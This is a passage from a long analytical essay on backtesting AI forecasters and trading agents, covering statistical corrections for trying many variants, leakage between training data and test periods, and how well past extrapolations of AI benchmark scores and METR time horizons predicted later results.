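Passing this test does not rule out luck. At exactly the minimum length, the best of 100 worthless variants will still beat the claimed advantage about 43% of the time. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and the results roughly normal. Bailey and colleagues note that assuming independence makes the formula conservative, since similar trials count as fewer independent ones. They suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, a method for finding the main independent patterns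 in a set of data.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a reported ratio for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The researcher first records the Sharpe ratio of every trial, then calculates the ratio that the luckiest one would reach without skill:

SR₀ = s × E[max_N],

where s is the standard deviation of the ratios across trials. This assumes that the trials' ratios follow a normal distribution, centered on zero if none has skill. The second step compares the winner's ratio, SR, with this threshold:

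DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(n − 1) / √(1 − aSR + (b − 1)SR²/4)].

Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. n is the number of returns, a is their skewness and b is their kurtosis. Skewness is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

For a forecaster, each question counts as one return. Suppose the best of 100 variants beats the baseline by an average of 0.04 on 300 independent questions, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so SR is 0.2. If the spread across trials is what luck alone would produce, s is 1/√300, or 0.058, and SR₀ is 0.146. With normally distributed differences, the deflated ratio is 0.82, below the 0.95 that researchers usually want. If the developer had tried only one variant, SR₀ would be zero and the ratio would be above 0.999. The probability that the variant has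 skill also depends on how common good variants are, so the 0.82 should not be read as that probability.

The correction for skewness matters for overconfident forecasters. Suppose some events each have a 90% chance of happening, and the baseline forecasts 0.90 while the variant forecasts 0.99. The variant gains about 0.01 each time the event happens and loses 0.17 each time it doesn't, so on average it does worse by 0.008. On 20 such questions, there is a 12% chance that every event happens and the variant looks better on every question. The formula wouldn't help in that case, because it can penalize rare losses only if some of them appear in the backtest.

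There is some evidence that the method separates luck from skill when the truth is known. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, simulated markets in which some strategies had a real advantage. The deflated Sharpe ratio ranked a strategy with an advantage above one without it 98.8% of the time. Adding four other checks, including two described below, raised this only to 98.9%. On real market data that they had set aside, the combined score had a correlation of 0.013 with later performance, which is no better than chance. This doesn't show that the method fails, because few of the real strategies seem to have had any advantage left to find. The three researchers are from Minerva, which runs a backtesting platform, so the result they reported is unfavorable to their own product.

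### White's Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests whether the best model from a search beats a benchmark, without assuming that the trials are independent. The test compares the actual winner with the winners that luck would produce in many reshuffled versions of the data. On a forecasting backtest it would work like this:

1. For every variant and question, subtract the variant's Brier score from the baseline's. Average the differences for each variant and note the largest average.
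2. Draw 300 questions at random from the original 300, allowing repeats. Use the same draw for every variant, so that variants that tend to succeed together still do.
3. Calculate each variant's average on this draw and subtract its original average. This removes any real advantage and leaves only the luck of the draw. Note the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest result exceeds the one from step 1.

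White designed the test for market data, where one day's result can depend on the previous day's, so his version draws blocks of consecutive days. With event questions, the developer should draw whole groups, such as all the questions about one election. Ten groups would give only a rough answer. The test also assumes that the variants' performance relative to the baseline follows a stable pattern over time, and it requires the scores of every variant, including the failures.

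In his own example, White built 3,654 models to predict the daily return of the S&P 500, one for each combination of three out of 29 common trading indicators. From June 1991 to May 1994, the best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a forecast based on the past average. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.0036, which would be strong evidence of skill. The Reality Check gave a p-value of 0.204, so a search of this size could easily have found such a model by luck. This p-value rose only slowly as he added models, because many of them made similar forecasts.

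The test can be too strict when a search includes very bad variants. Step 3 treats every variant as if it were as good as the baseline, so a terrible prompt with highly variable scores can still raise the standard that the winner has to meet. Hansen's Superior Predictive Ability test (2005) refines the method by dividing each variant's average by its standard error and no longer treating clearly inferior variants as equal to the baseline. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the change as re-centering the distribution to improve the test's power, meaning its ability to detect real skill. A later extension by Romano and Wolf identifies every variant that beats the baseline, which is useful to a developer who wants to combine several good prompts.

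When trials are independent, there is a simpler correction. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, describe how Harvey and Liu convert the p-value p of a single test into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the best of n. A result with p = 0.05 becomes 0.40 after ten trials. The Reality Check should give about the same answer in this case, so the formula shows how the earlier result, an advantage of 0.04 for the best of 100 variants, would do under the different methods:

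| | 300 independent questions | Ten groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors above zero | 3.46 | 1.75 |
| p-value, ignoring the other 99 trials | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| p-value, corrected for 100 trials | 0.026 | 0.98 |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio (0.95 or more to pass) | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Minimum number of questions | 160 | 624 |

On the grouped questions, the winner's result looks significant by itself, but the best of 100 worthless variants would usually do better by luck. On the independent questions, the corrected p-value is below the usual limit of 0.05, because 100 worthless variants would rarely produce a winner this good. The deflated ratio still falls short of 0.95, a stricter threshold that requires confidence that the winner's true ratio is higher than the ratio expected from the luckiest worthless variant. The winner would need an advantage of about 0.038 to pass the p-value test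 and about 0.048 to pass the deflated ratio test. The corrected p-value seems the better guide to whether a search found anything.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey's group also developed a test of the selection process itself, which Koshiyama and Firoozye describe. The researcher divides the test period into an even number of equal blocks, finds the best variant on half of them, and ranks that variant against the others on the remaining blocks. The researcher repeats this for every possible choice of half the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen variant ranks below the median on the remaining blocks.

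Here is an invented example with three prompts, scored on equal numbers of questions in four quarters:

| Brier score | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.178 |
| Prompt B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.180 |
| Prompt C | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.190 |

There are six ways to choose two quarters out of four:

| Quarters used to choose | Winner | Its rank in the other two quarters |
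|---|---|---|
| Q1 and Q2 | A | 3rd |
| Q1 and Q3 | A | 3rd |
| Q1 and Q4 | B | 2nd |
| Q2 and Q3 | A | 2nd |
| Q2 and Q4 | B | 2nd |
| Q3 and Q4 | C | 3rd |

The winner fell below the median in three of six cases, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 50%, about what equally good prompts would give. Prompt A has the best average, but the developer has no good reason to prefer it. If one prompt were clearly better in every quarter, the probability would be 0%. A real test would use more blocks, since 16 blocks can be split in half in 12,870 ways.

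The method doesn't require the Sharpe ratio or assume a normal distribution, so it can be applied directly to Brier scores. It does require every variant's score in every block, and it evaluates only the choice between variants. If all 100 prompts copy the market price badly, one of them can still reliably score better than the rest.

Koshiyama and Firoozye raise two objections. Recombining the blocks breaks up the order of events, and the 12,870 splits are far from independent because they reuse the same blocks. The first objection is less serious if the developer doesn't retrain the forecaster between blocks, although questions that span a boundary may call for a gap, or embargo, between the blocks. A bigger problem is that a single event can affect the results in many blocks. If a prompt favors the candidate who won in November 2024, it may do well in all four quarters of 2025. It would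 then score best on both halves of almost every split, and the estimated probability of overfitting would be low even though the prompt's success came from one lucky guess. Blocks need different as-of dates for the same reason that Paleka and colleagues want separate test periods.

### Counting trials in practice

All of these methods depend on an honest count of trials, which developers rarely publish. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, a November 2026 trading study, kept such a count by logging every variant it evaluated, including filters, ways of presenting the news, models, baselines and trading strategies. The researchers chose between models using two quarters of 2025, recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of their plan and code so that later changes would be detectable, and then unlocked the outcomes for January to July 2026 once.

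The ledger held 545 trials by the time the strategies were evaluated. The highest deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.024, for a small portfolio that traded on only a few days. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. The portfolio's yearly Sharpe ratio after costs was 1.50 over about 140 trading days, or 1.12 standard errors above zero. The best of 545 worthless trials would be 3.08 standard errors above zero on average. The portfolio is therefore 1.96 standard errors below that average, which corresponds to a probability of 0.025.

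The correction didn't change the conclusion here, since 1.12 standard errors would not be significant even for a single trial, and the other main portfolios lost money after costs. Selection did more visible harm in the study's exploratory work, a search for conditions, such as a certain type or time of news, under which a model could predict price changes after the market opened. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, eight passed a strict rule on the 2025 data, and trading strategies based on them had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. In 2026, five of the eight effects reversed direction and the other three were small.

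The main model's results also weakened in the 2026 test. The daily rank correlation between its predictions and actual price moves was 0.055 and 0.065 in the two quarters used for selection, then 0.020 in the test. The model was selected because it had the highest correlation among the eligible candidates, so some decline was likely. But the drop from 0.065 to 0.020 is only about twice its standard error, and market conditions may also have changed.

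The exploratory work tripled the number of trials in the ledger to 1,620 but raised the threshold by only about 10%, from 3.08 to 3.39 standard errors. A developer who can't remember whether they ran 500 or 1,500 trials can therefore still make a useful correction, but one who runs 500 and reports a single trial will be badly wrong.

It is less clear whose trials belong in the count. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who study the same data should be penalized for each other's attempts, and whether anyone can design a strategy without being influenced by what is known to have worked. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White dealt with this by taking the 26 trading rules reported in an earlier study and adding others that traders might have tried. They then ran the Reality Check on the whole collection, using 100 years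 of daily data on the Dow Jones index.

Forecasting benchmarks have the same problem when many teams tune their systems on one public set of past questions. White's method can partly solve this, because a team can continue the search where another stopped, using only the best result so far, the largest lucky result from each random draw, and the list of draws. Benchmark organizers could keep these records and update them with every submission, without any team revealing its prompts. The records would still miss variants that teams scored privately and never submitted.

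### Evidence from published trading strategies

Finance also has decades of evidence on how strategies perform after researchers select them. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* cites a 2016 finding by McLean and Pontiff that the returns to published predictors of share prices shrink outside the original sample and after publication. A decline between the end of the sample and publication points to overfitting or a change in the market, because investors can't yet trade on the paper. A decline after publication may also mean that investors read the paper and competed the profit away.

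Yin and colleagues cite another comparison, in which backtested Sharpe ratios poorly predicted the live returns of strategies that users had submitted to the trading platform Quantopian. They also cite Harvey and colleagues, who recommend that a new predictor be at least 3.0 standard errors from zero, rather than the conventional 2.0, because researchers have already tested hundreds of predictors. In the forecasting example with 300 independent questions, this would raise the required advantage from 0.023 to 0.035. With 100 worthless variants, the chance that at least one passes would fall from 90% to 13%.

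Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen disputed the view that most findings in finance are flukes. They argued in 2023 that most published predictors replicate if researchers combine the evidence properly. Many predictors are versions of the same idea, so success with one makes success with the others more believable. Correcting each one as if it were unrelated to the rest ignores that information.

The same reasoning applies to 100 variants of a forecaster. Suppose the best one is 0.04 ahead of the baseline, with a standard error of 0.0115, and the spread of all 100 scores suggests that the variants' true advantages have a standard deviation of 0.01. A standard statistical estimate then reduces the winner's lead over the average variant to about 43% of its observed size (0.01²/(0.01² + 0.0115²)). If the average variant is no better than the baseline, the winner's estimated advantage over the baseline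 is 0.017. If the average variant is 0.02 ahead, the estimate is 0.029. So a developer whose variants nearly all beat the baseline has better evidence than one with a single outstanding prompt, unless the variants all benefited from the same lucky guess.

Forecasts of most events should hold up better after publication than trading strategies do, because publishing a good prompt doesn't make an election harder to predict. But if enough people use the same system to bet on a prediction market, the market price will come to reflect its forecasts. The system will then lose its advantage over the market and appear less skilled, even if its Brier score stays the same.

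## Keeping training data and test periods apart

Correcting a score for the number of variants tried doesn't help if the forecaster has already trained on events from the test period. People who test trading strategies build and test their models on the same historical records, so they have developed rules about which records a model may use and as of what date.

### Figures as people knew them at the time

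One rule is to use point-in-time data, records kept as they were known on each past date, without later corrections. The standard example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. It had overstated its profits for years, and shortly before the collapse it restated its results for 1997 to 2000. Many databases replaced the old figures with the corrected ones. In a backtest as of June 2001, a model given the corrected profits might avoid Enron's shares, but investors at the time had only the false figures.

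Even the date of the restatement is uncertain. *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (Breitschwerdt, 2015) puts it in October 2001, while Clayton, Scoggins and Westley (2002) put it in November. Anyone running a backtest with an as-of date between the two would have to determine which is right.

Ordinary corrections cause the same problem without any fraud. Siemens ended its 2012 financial year on 30 September. It announced an operating income of €7,044 million on 8 November, changed this to €6,929 million in its audited report on 28 November, and restated it as €6,372 million a year later. An ordinary database keeps only the latest figure and files it under 30 September. Researchers know that companies take weeks to report, so they delay every figure by a fixed number of days. Breitschwerdt compared the results for a researcher using the database in September 2014:

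| As-of date | Known at the time | Database, 45-day delay | Database, 75-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2012 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 15 November 2012 | €7,044m | €6,372m | Nothing |
| 30 November 2012 | €6,929m | €6,372m | Nothing |
| 31 December 2012 | €6,929m | €6,372m | €6,372m |

Neither delay produces the right number, and the longer one also withholds the result for five weeks after Siemens announced it. A researcher who ran the same backtest in September 2013 would have got €6,929 million instead, so nobody could reproduce the earlier result. Among more than 5,500 companies in developed markets, 78% restated their audited annual revenue within 400 days at least once between 1994 and 2014. Breitschwerdt's employer, S&P Capital IQ, sells point-in-time data and so has a commercial interest in such statistics, but the Siemens example doesn't depend on them.

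Revisions to official statistics can distort retrospective tests of AI forecasters. Governments publish a first estimate of economic growth and revise it for years. If a researcher takes both the background figures and the answers from today's database, the forecaster may receive a number that nobody had at the time, and the researcher may mark a correct forecast as wrong. The question has to specify which release counts.

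### Walk-forward testing, purging and the embargo

Point-in-time data keeps later corrections out of the records, but the researcher also has to keep later events out of the training data. In walk-forward testing, the researcher trains a model on data up to the end of 2022, for example, and tests it on 2023, then trains it on data up to the end of 2023 and tests it on 2024, and so on. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends this method. The usual alternative in machine learning is cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and tests on each in turn after training on the others, so some of the training data comes from after the test period.

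Even when examples are sorted by date, a training example can overlap the test period, because it can cover months. A question that opened in May and resolved in August starts before a test period that begins in July, but its answer comes from within that period. Purging removes training examples whose outcomes overlap the test period. An embargo adds a gap between the end of the training data and the start of the test. Marcos López de Prado introduced purging for a version of cross-validation in which the gap comes after the test period instead, because test events can affect later data.

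Suppose the test period is July to September 2025 and the embargo lasts one month. In chronological order, the rules treat five training questions like this:

| Question opened → resolved | Walk-forward test | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| January → March 2025 | Kept | Kept |
| April → mid-June 2025 | Removed by the embargo | Kept |
| May → August 2025 | Purged | Purged |
| October → November 2025 | Removed as too late | Removed by the embargo |
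| November → December 2025 | Removed as too late | Kept |

Cross-validation can produce more test results from a short history than walk-forward testing, which gives only one complete test history. Dividing the data into six periods and testing on every pair gives 15 splits, which can be recombined into five complete test histories. Santoni and colleagues describe a trading platform that uses this method to search for strategies.

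For a forecaster built on a language model, though, the last row of the table is a serious problem. In price data, one day's influence on later days mostly fades, so removing a few weeks may be enough. Facts don't fade in the same way. In July 2025, Ukraine's parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister. A training question from that November, or from years later, that mentions "Prime Minister Svyrydenko" gives away the answer to a July test question about who would get the job, so only the walk-forward version is safe here.

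In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of overlapping training and test periods. They trained two small language models on data from 2020 to 2022 about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, then tested them on the first half of 2022. One model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and the other's from 55% to 77%. On data outside the training set, their accuracy fell by 22% and 18% of its earlier level. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that training had greatly improved both models.

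### Training forecasters on resolved questions

Developers increasingly train language models on resolved questions, rewarding accurate forecasts. Leakage can then occur within the training data, even if the test period is separate. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and is later asked who will win the primaries. The winner of the election must have won a primary first, so the model can answer without forecasting. Training still rewards the answer, so the model may learn to recall later events instead of forecasting, which is useless for questions about the future.

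Sorting the training questions by resolution date prevents this. The model trains on the primaries first and can legitimately use their results when it reaches the election. But Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then trains only on short-range prediction. For example, a question that opened in January 2024 might ask who would win that November. The model reaches it after training on questions that resolved through October, including who the nominees were, so a ten-month forecast becomes a forecast of a few days. Paleka and colleagues would like a way to penalize memorization during training, but don't offer one.

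It isn't clear how much the order of training questions matters in practice. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster called OpenForecaster on OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions written from news. They found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled training. One possible reason is that their method only rewards the model's own guesses, so it teaches few facts about questions the model never gets right. They also compared the two versions on questions for which the model received news up to a month before the resolution date, so the comparison couldn't test whether either version had learned to predict a year ahead. They did test the finished model on questions running to 2028 and found that its answers had become more consistent with one another, though this doesn't mean the answers were accurate.

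Leaks in the wording of training questions had a much clearer effect. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unedited questions, many of which contained their own answers, it became worse at forecasting. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed made it better. Unlike leakage in a test, which only inflates a forecaster's score, leakage in training can make the forecaster itself worse.

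OpenForecaster's periods are mostly well separated. Its training questions resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, the month in which the underlying model, Qwen3, came out. The 302 test questions run from May to August 2025. Chandak and colleagues didn't look at the test results until they had finished the design, and they took the news from monthly snapshots rather than live search. I would still change three things:

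- They made their design choices using 207 questions from July 2025, in the middle of the test period. The test questions came from other newspapers, but those newspapers covered many of the same events. The choices were broad ones, such as which reward to use, so they probably passed on little information about July. Using questions from before May would have removed the doubt.
- There is no gap between training and testing. If a test question resolved on 10 May, its news articles would stop on 10 April, but the training questions would continue to the end of the month. The model could then have learned about events from after the question's as-of date.
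- News articles sometimes report events late, so a question's recorded resolution date can be later than the event. The news supplied with it may then include the answer. For the test questions, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which the answer was known. They skipped this step for the training questions because of its cost.

OpenForecaster has 8 billion parameters but got a better Brier score on the test than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It had trained on events up to April 2025, while the larger model's stated cutoff is in 2024, which may explain part of the lead. Both models received the same news articles, which should have reduced this advantage.

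### Do losses after the cutoff prove leakage?

The simplest check on a trading system is to run it on a period after its model's cutoff. *Profit Mirage* tested five published trading agents this way, all using GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. The paper concluded that the agents had been relying on memorized history.

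Leakage probably contributed, given how well GPT-4o recalls past prices. But even when two periods have the same overall return, different strategies may do well in each, and six months is a very short test. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between two such periods has a standard error of about 2. A fall from 3 to 1.5 could easily be due to chance. All five agents' performance fell, but they shared a model, a market and the same two periods, so their results aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

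*Profit Mirage* also reports a longer test, from July 2024 to June 2025, in which all three multi-agent systems still beat buying and holding on each of six assets. One of them, TradingAgents, made 59% trading Nvidia shares, compared with 28% for holding them. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff.

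Another experiment in the paper avoids the problem of a changing market by staying in one period. The researchers altered the agents' information on ten stocks in 2022 and early 2023, for example by deleting an earnings report or replacing the prices with a random series. FinMem kept the same prediction most often, 82% of the time, and even TradingAgents did so 69% of the time. An agent that relies on its inputs should change its predictions more often. However, an agent that nearly always recommends buying would also score high, even if it remembered nothing. Repeating the experiment on stocks after the cutoff would show how much of this consistency comes from memory.

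*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared language models with simple trading rules, which can't draw on memorized outcomes. The test used a popular open-source trading system and five large technology stocks, over the same two periods as *Profit Mirage*. It also included models from the company PiT-Inference with an effective training cutoff of January 2020, before both periods. The table shows each return minus the return from buying and holding, in percentage points.

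| Trader | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| PiT-Inference, small model | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| PiT-Inference, large model | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Follow moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
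| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The rules' results changed by as much as 11 points in either direction, so a loss of 10 points could occur without leakage. The three ordinary models lost more than that, which suggests that memory played some part. The steady results of the PiT-Inference models also suggest this, but the small one did almost exactly as well as buying and holding, and a trader that does little else will look steady in any market.

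DeepSeek's result is the hardest to interpret. Benhenda gives the model's training cutoff as July 2024, the month the second period begins. But *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with date instructions, puts the cutoff at December 2024 or January 2025. If that is right, nearly the whole second period came before the cutoff, and the largest fall in the table can't be due to the test moving past the cutoff. The model might have remembered 2021 better than late 2024, or its strategy might have suited 2021 better.

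Benhenda also argues that memory makes larger models do worse in the new period. But the larger of the two Llama models lost less and finished ahead. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept and recommends at least 20 to 30 stocks and four or more periods. New periods would be especially valuable, because both studies depend on the same two half-years.

### Models trained only on older text

A cleaner comparison tests models with different training cutoffs on the same market. The *DatedGPT* series allows this because it includes twelve models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Its developers trained each one from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, selected by the year a crawler copied each page. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't report events from 2016.

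Teaching the models to follow instructions was harder, because people or recent language models wrote the usual training examples and may have included later knowledge. The developers instead had a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turn documents from each year into about 60,000 questions and answers. Each pair could use only words from its source document and a fixed list of connecting words such as pronouns, and a script rejected any pair that broke this rule. This keeps new facts out, but a recent model could still choose facts that later became important, which would be a milder form of the ranking bias in search engines.

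To check the cutoffs, they measured how well each model predicted the wording of company news headlines from 2013 to 2024. For the 2020 model, the headlines became steadily harder to predict after 2020, and the other models showed the same pattern around their own cutoffs. This average could miss a few misdated pages in the training data, but it would reveal any large amount of text from after the cutoff.

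The developers then had the models label 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. In the clean version, they labeled each year's headlines with the previous year's model, and in the other version they used the 2024 model for all of them.

| | Clean models | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in next-day return per standard deviation of the label | 0.283 points | 0.330 points |
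| Sharpe ratio of trading on the labels | 3.20 | 3.65 |

Later knowledge therefore seems to have improved the results by about 15%. Both versions used the same headlines and days, so a changed market can't explain the difference. The 2024 model may also be slightly better at processing language, since it averages 41.8 on general language tests compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model.

The developers' main estimate of lookahead bias, finance's name for this kind of leakage, is much larger, at 0.264 percentage points. It comes from fitting the equation

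return = β₁ × clean label + β₂ × (2024 label − clean label),

plus adjustments for the company and the date. They treat a positive β₂ as the effect of later knowledge. But rearranging the equation gives (β₁ − β₂) × clean label + β₂ × 2024 label, so β₂ is just the weight on the 2024 model's opinion once the clean model's opinion is taken into account. Two analysts who make different mistakes would both get a positive weight, even if neither knew the future. A second model with the same cutoff as the clean one might therefore show a "premium" too, and would make a good control. Until someone runs it, the difference between 0.283 and 0.330 is the better guide.

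The main objection to date-limited models is that they are too weak to represent the systems people want to test. The 2024 DatedGPT model gets about 24% on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark on which guessing would get 25% and Gemma 3 scored 77.9%. It can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for the five news extracts that OpenForecaster receives with each question, which take up 2,560. It can label a headline but can't weigh the evidence on whether a government will fall. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing about a leading model if this one forecast badly in a clean backtest.

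Its 15% estimate of leakage doesn't apply to leading models either. Larger models can remember far more, so the estimate is probably too low for them, even on the same task. The developers accept that their models can't replace leading ones and present them as a tool for studying lookahead bias. They are useful for that because a researcher can change the cutoff while keeping nearly everything else the same.

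This approach would be very hard to scale up. Training one DatedGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about 2,000 hours on a single A100 chip. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would need nearly 40,000 times as much computation. A researcher would need a separate model for each as-of date, and new training methods would soon make them all outdated. PiT-Inference offers a model of more than 500 billion parameters with a January 2020 cutoff, but *Look-Ahead-Bench* doesn't explain how the company enforces that cutoff. Before relying on the model, a researcher should test it with questions about unpredictable events after that date, as *LLMLagBench* did with other models.

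## Backtests of forecasts about AI capabilities

Forecasting AI progress by fitting a curve to past benchmark scores avoids leakage from a language model's training data. But the researcher already knows how the period turned out when choosing the benchmark, the starting date and the shape of the curve. Researchers have backtested both extrapolations of this kind and language models that predict the results of AI research.

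### Six ways to extrapolate a benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it, using an S-shaped curve because a score can't pass 100%. The other four first predict a measure of general ability and then convert it into a score. That measure is either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

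One method forecasts benchmark scores from the release date through Elo. It fits a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time and extends it to the target date. It then converts the predicted rating into a benchmark score using a curve fitted to all the models.

Pimpale and colleagues used a form of walk-forward testing. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and tested each method on the last three groups in turn. They counted only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten (or, for the methods based on computation, that no model trained with less computation had beaten). The table shows the typical error, where 0.1 is 10 percentage points on a benchmark.

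| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The worst method combined training computation and Elo. Its error was twice that of most other methods, even though training computation predicts Elo very well within the existing data, with an R² above 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). A close fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast even a few months ahead.

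Pimpale and colleagues made their real forecasts with the method that predicts from release date through Elo, although it came second in the backtest. They chose it partly because release dates and Elo ratings are public, while developers of leading models rarely publish how much computation they used and many models lack some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. Luck therefore influenced the choice less than if they had simply taken the method with the best backtest score. The gap between first and second place is probably not meaningful, since each test period had only a few frontier models.

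The backtest has two other weaknesses. Elo ratings change as new models join the site, so a strict test would need the ratings as they stood on each past date. Some of the test periods were only two months long, but the team later forecast scores almost a year ahead. The team acknowledges having little evidence about how the method performs over longer periods.

### The forecasts for January 2026

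The forecasts covered AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task on their own. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on real software bugs, and Cybench tests them on cybersecurity challenges. An agent's score depends heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. The team therefore made a separate forecast for each level of effort put into the setup.

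| Benchmark | Forecast, simple setup | Forecast, best public setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the results fell between the two forecasts. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a score of 80.9%, one of the highest published before the forecast date. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, which is within the method's typical error in the backtest. The forecast of 54% was much too low, since the best models had passed 70% by the end of 2025 on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard for a minimal agent. Pimpale and colleagues had expected an underestimate, because newer models were learning to reason at length before answering and nearly all the data in the study came from models that didn't.

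The Cybench result is harder to compare with the forecasts because Anthropic allowed ten attempts at each challenge. In autumn 2025, the company reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges, well above the higher forecast.

A well-known earlier forecast had a much larger error than these. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by the end of June 2022. The record at the time was 6.9%, and they predicted 12.7%. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in the last days before the deadline. That score also depended on the setup, because Google took the most common answer from many attempts. With a single attempt, Minerva scored 33.6%. A backtest would have helped little in 2021, because MATH was only a few months old and had almost no past scores to extrapolate.

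### How METR's doubling time depends on the period

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks that took from about a second to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

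where t is the time a person needs, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero. The model therefore succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, which is called its time horizon. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

The paper's headline estimate is that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, but it also reports faster growth in more recent periods. The last two columns of this table show predictions extrapolated at each rate from o3's 110 minutes.

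| Models fitted | Tasks | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | One month of work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | All | 207 days | 13 hours | December 2028 |
| 2023–2025 | Without the shortest | 172 days | 19 hours | May 2028 |
| 2024 | All | 143 days | 31 hours | November 2027 |
| 2024 | Without the shortest | About 3 months | About 160 hours | November 2026 |

The choice of period and tasks moves the last date by two years. METR's central estimate from the long trend was even later, in mid-2029, because o3 was already above the trend line. The growth rate matters far more than the accuracy of any one measurement. Kwa and colleagues calculate that if the true horizon of o1, an earlier model, were half the measured one, the one-month date would be about seven months later. Doubling the doubling time would delay it by almost five years.

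The three-month figure came from exploratory work, and the researchers considered it too fragile to extrapolate. To get a longer history, they created 66 very short tasks that even GPT-2 could sometimes do. This also let them check the 2023–2025 trend retrospectively by extending it back to 2019, and it agreed with the longer trend within the margin of error. The agreement is reassuring about the measurements, but it doesn't test whether the early data would have predicted the later models.

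Newer results provide such a test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon among public models at 27 hours. The 143-day rate came closest to predicting that horizon. The headline rate predicted less than half of it, and the three-month rate, based on the most recent data, predicted about six times too much.

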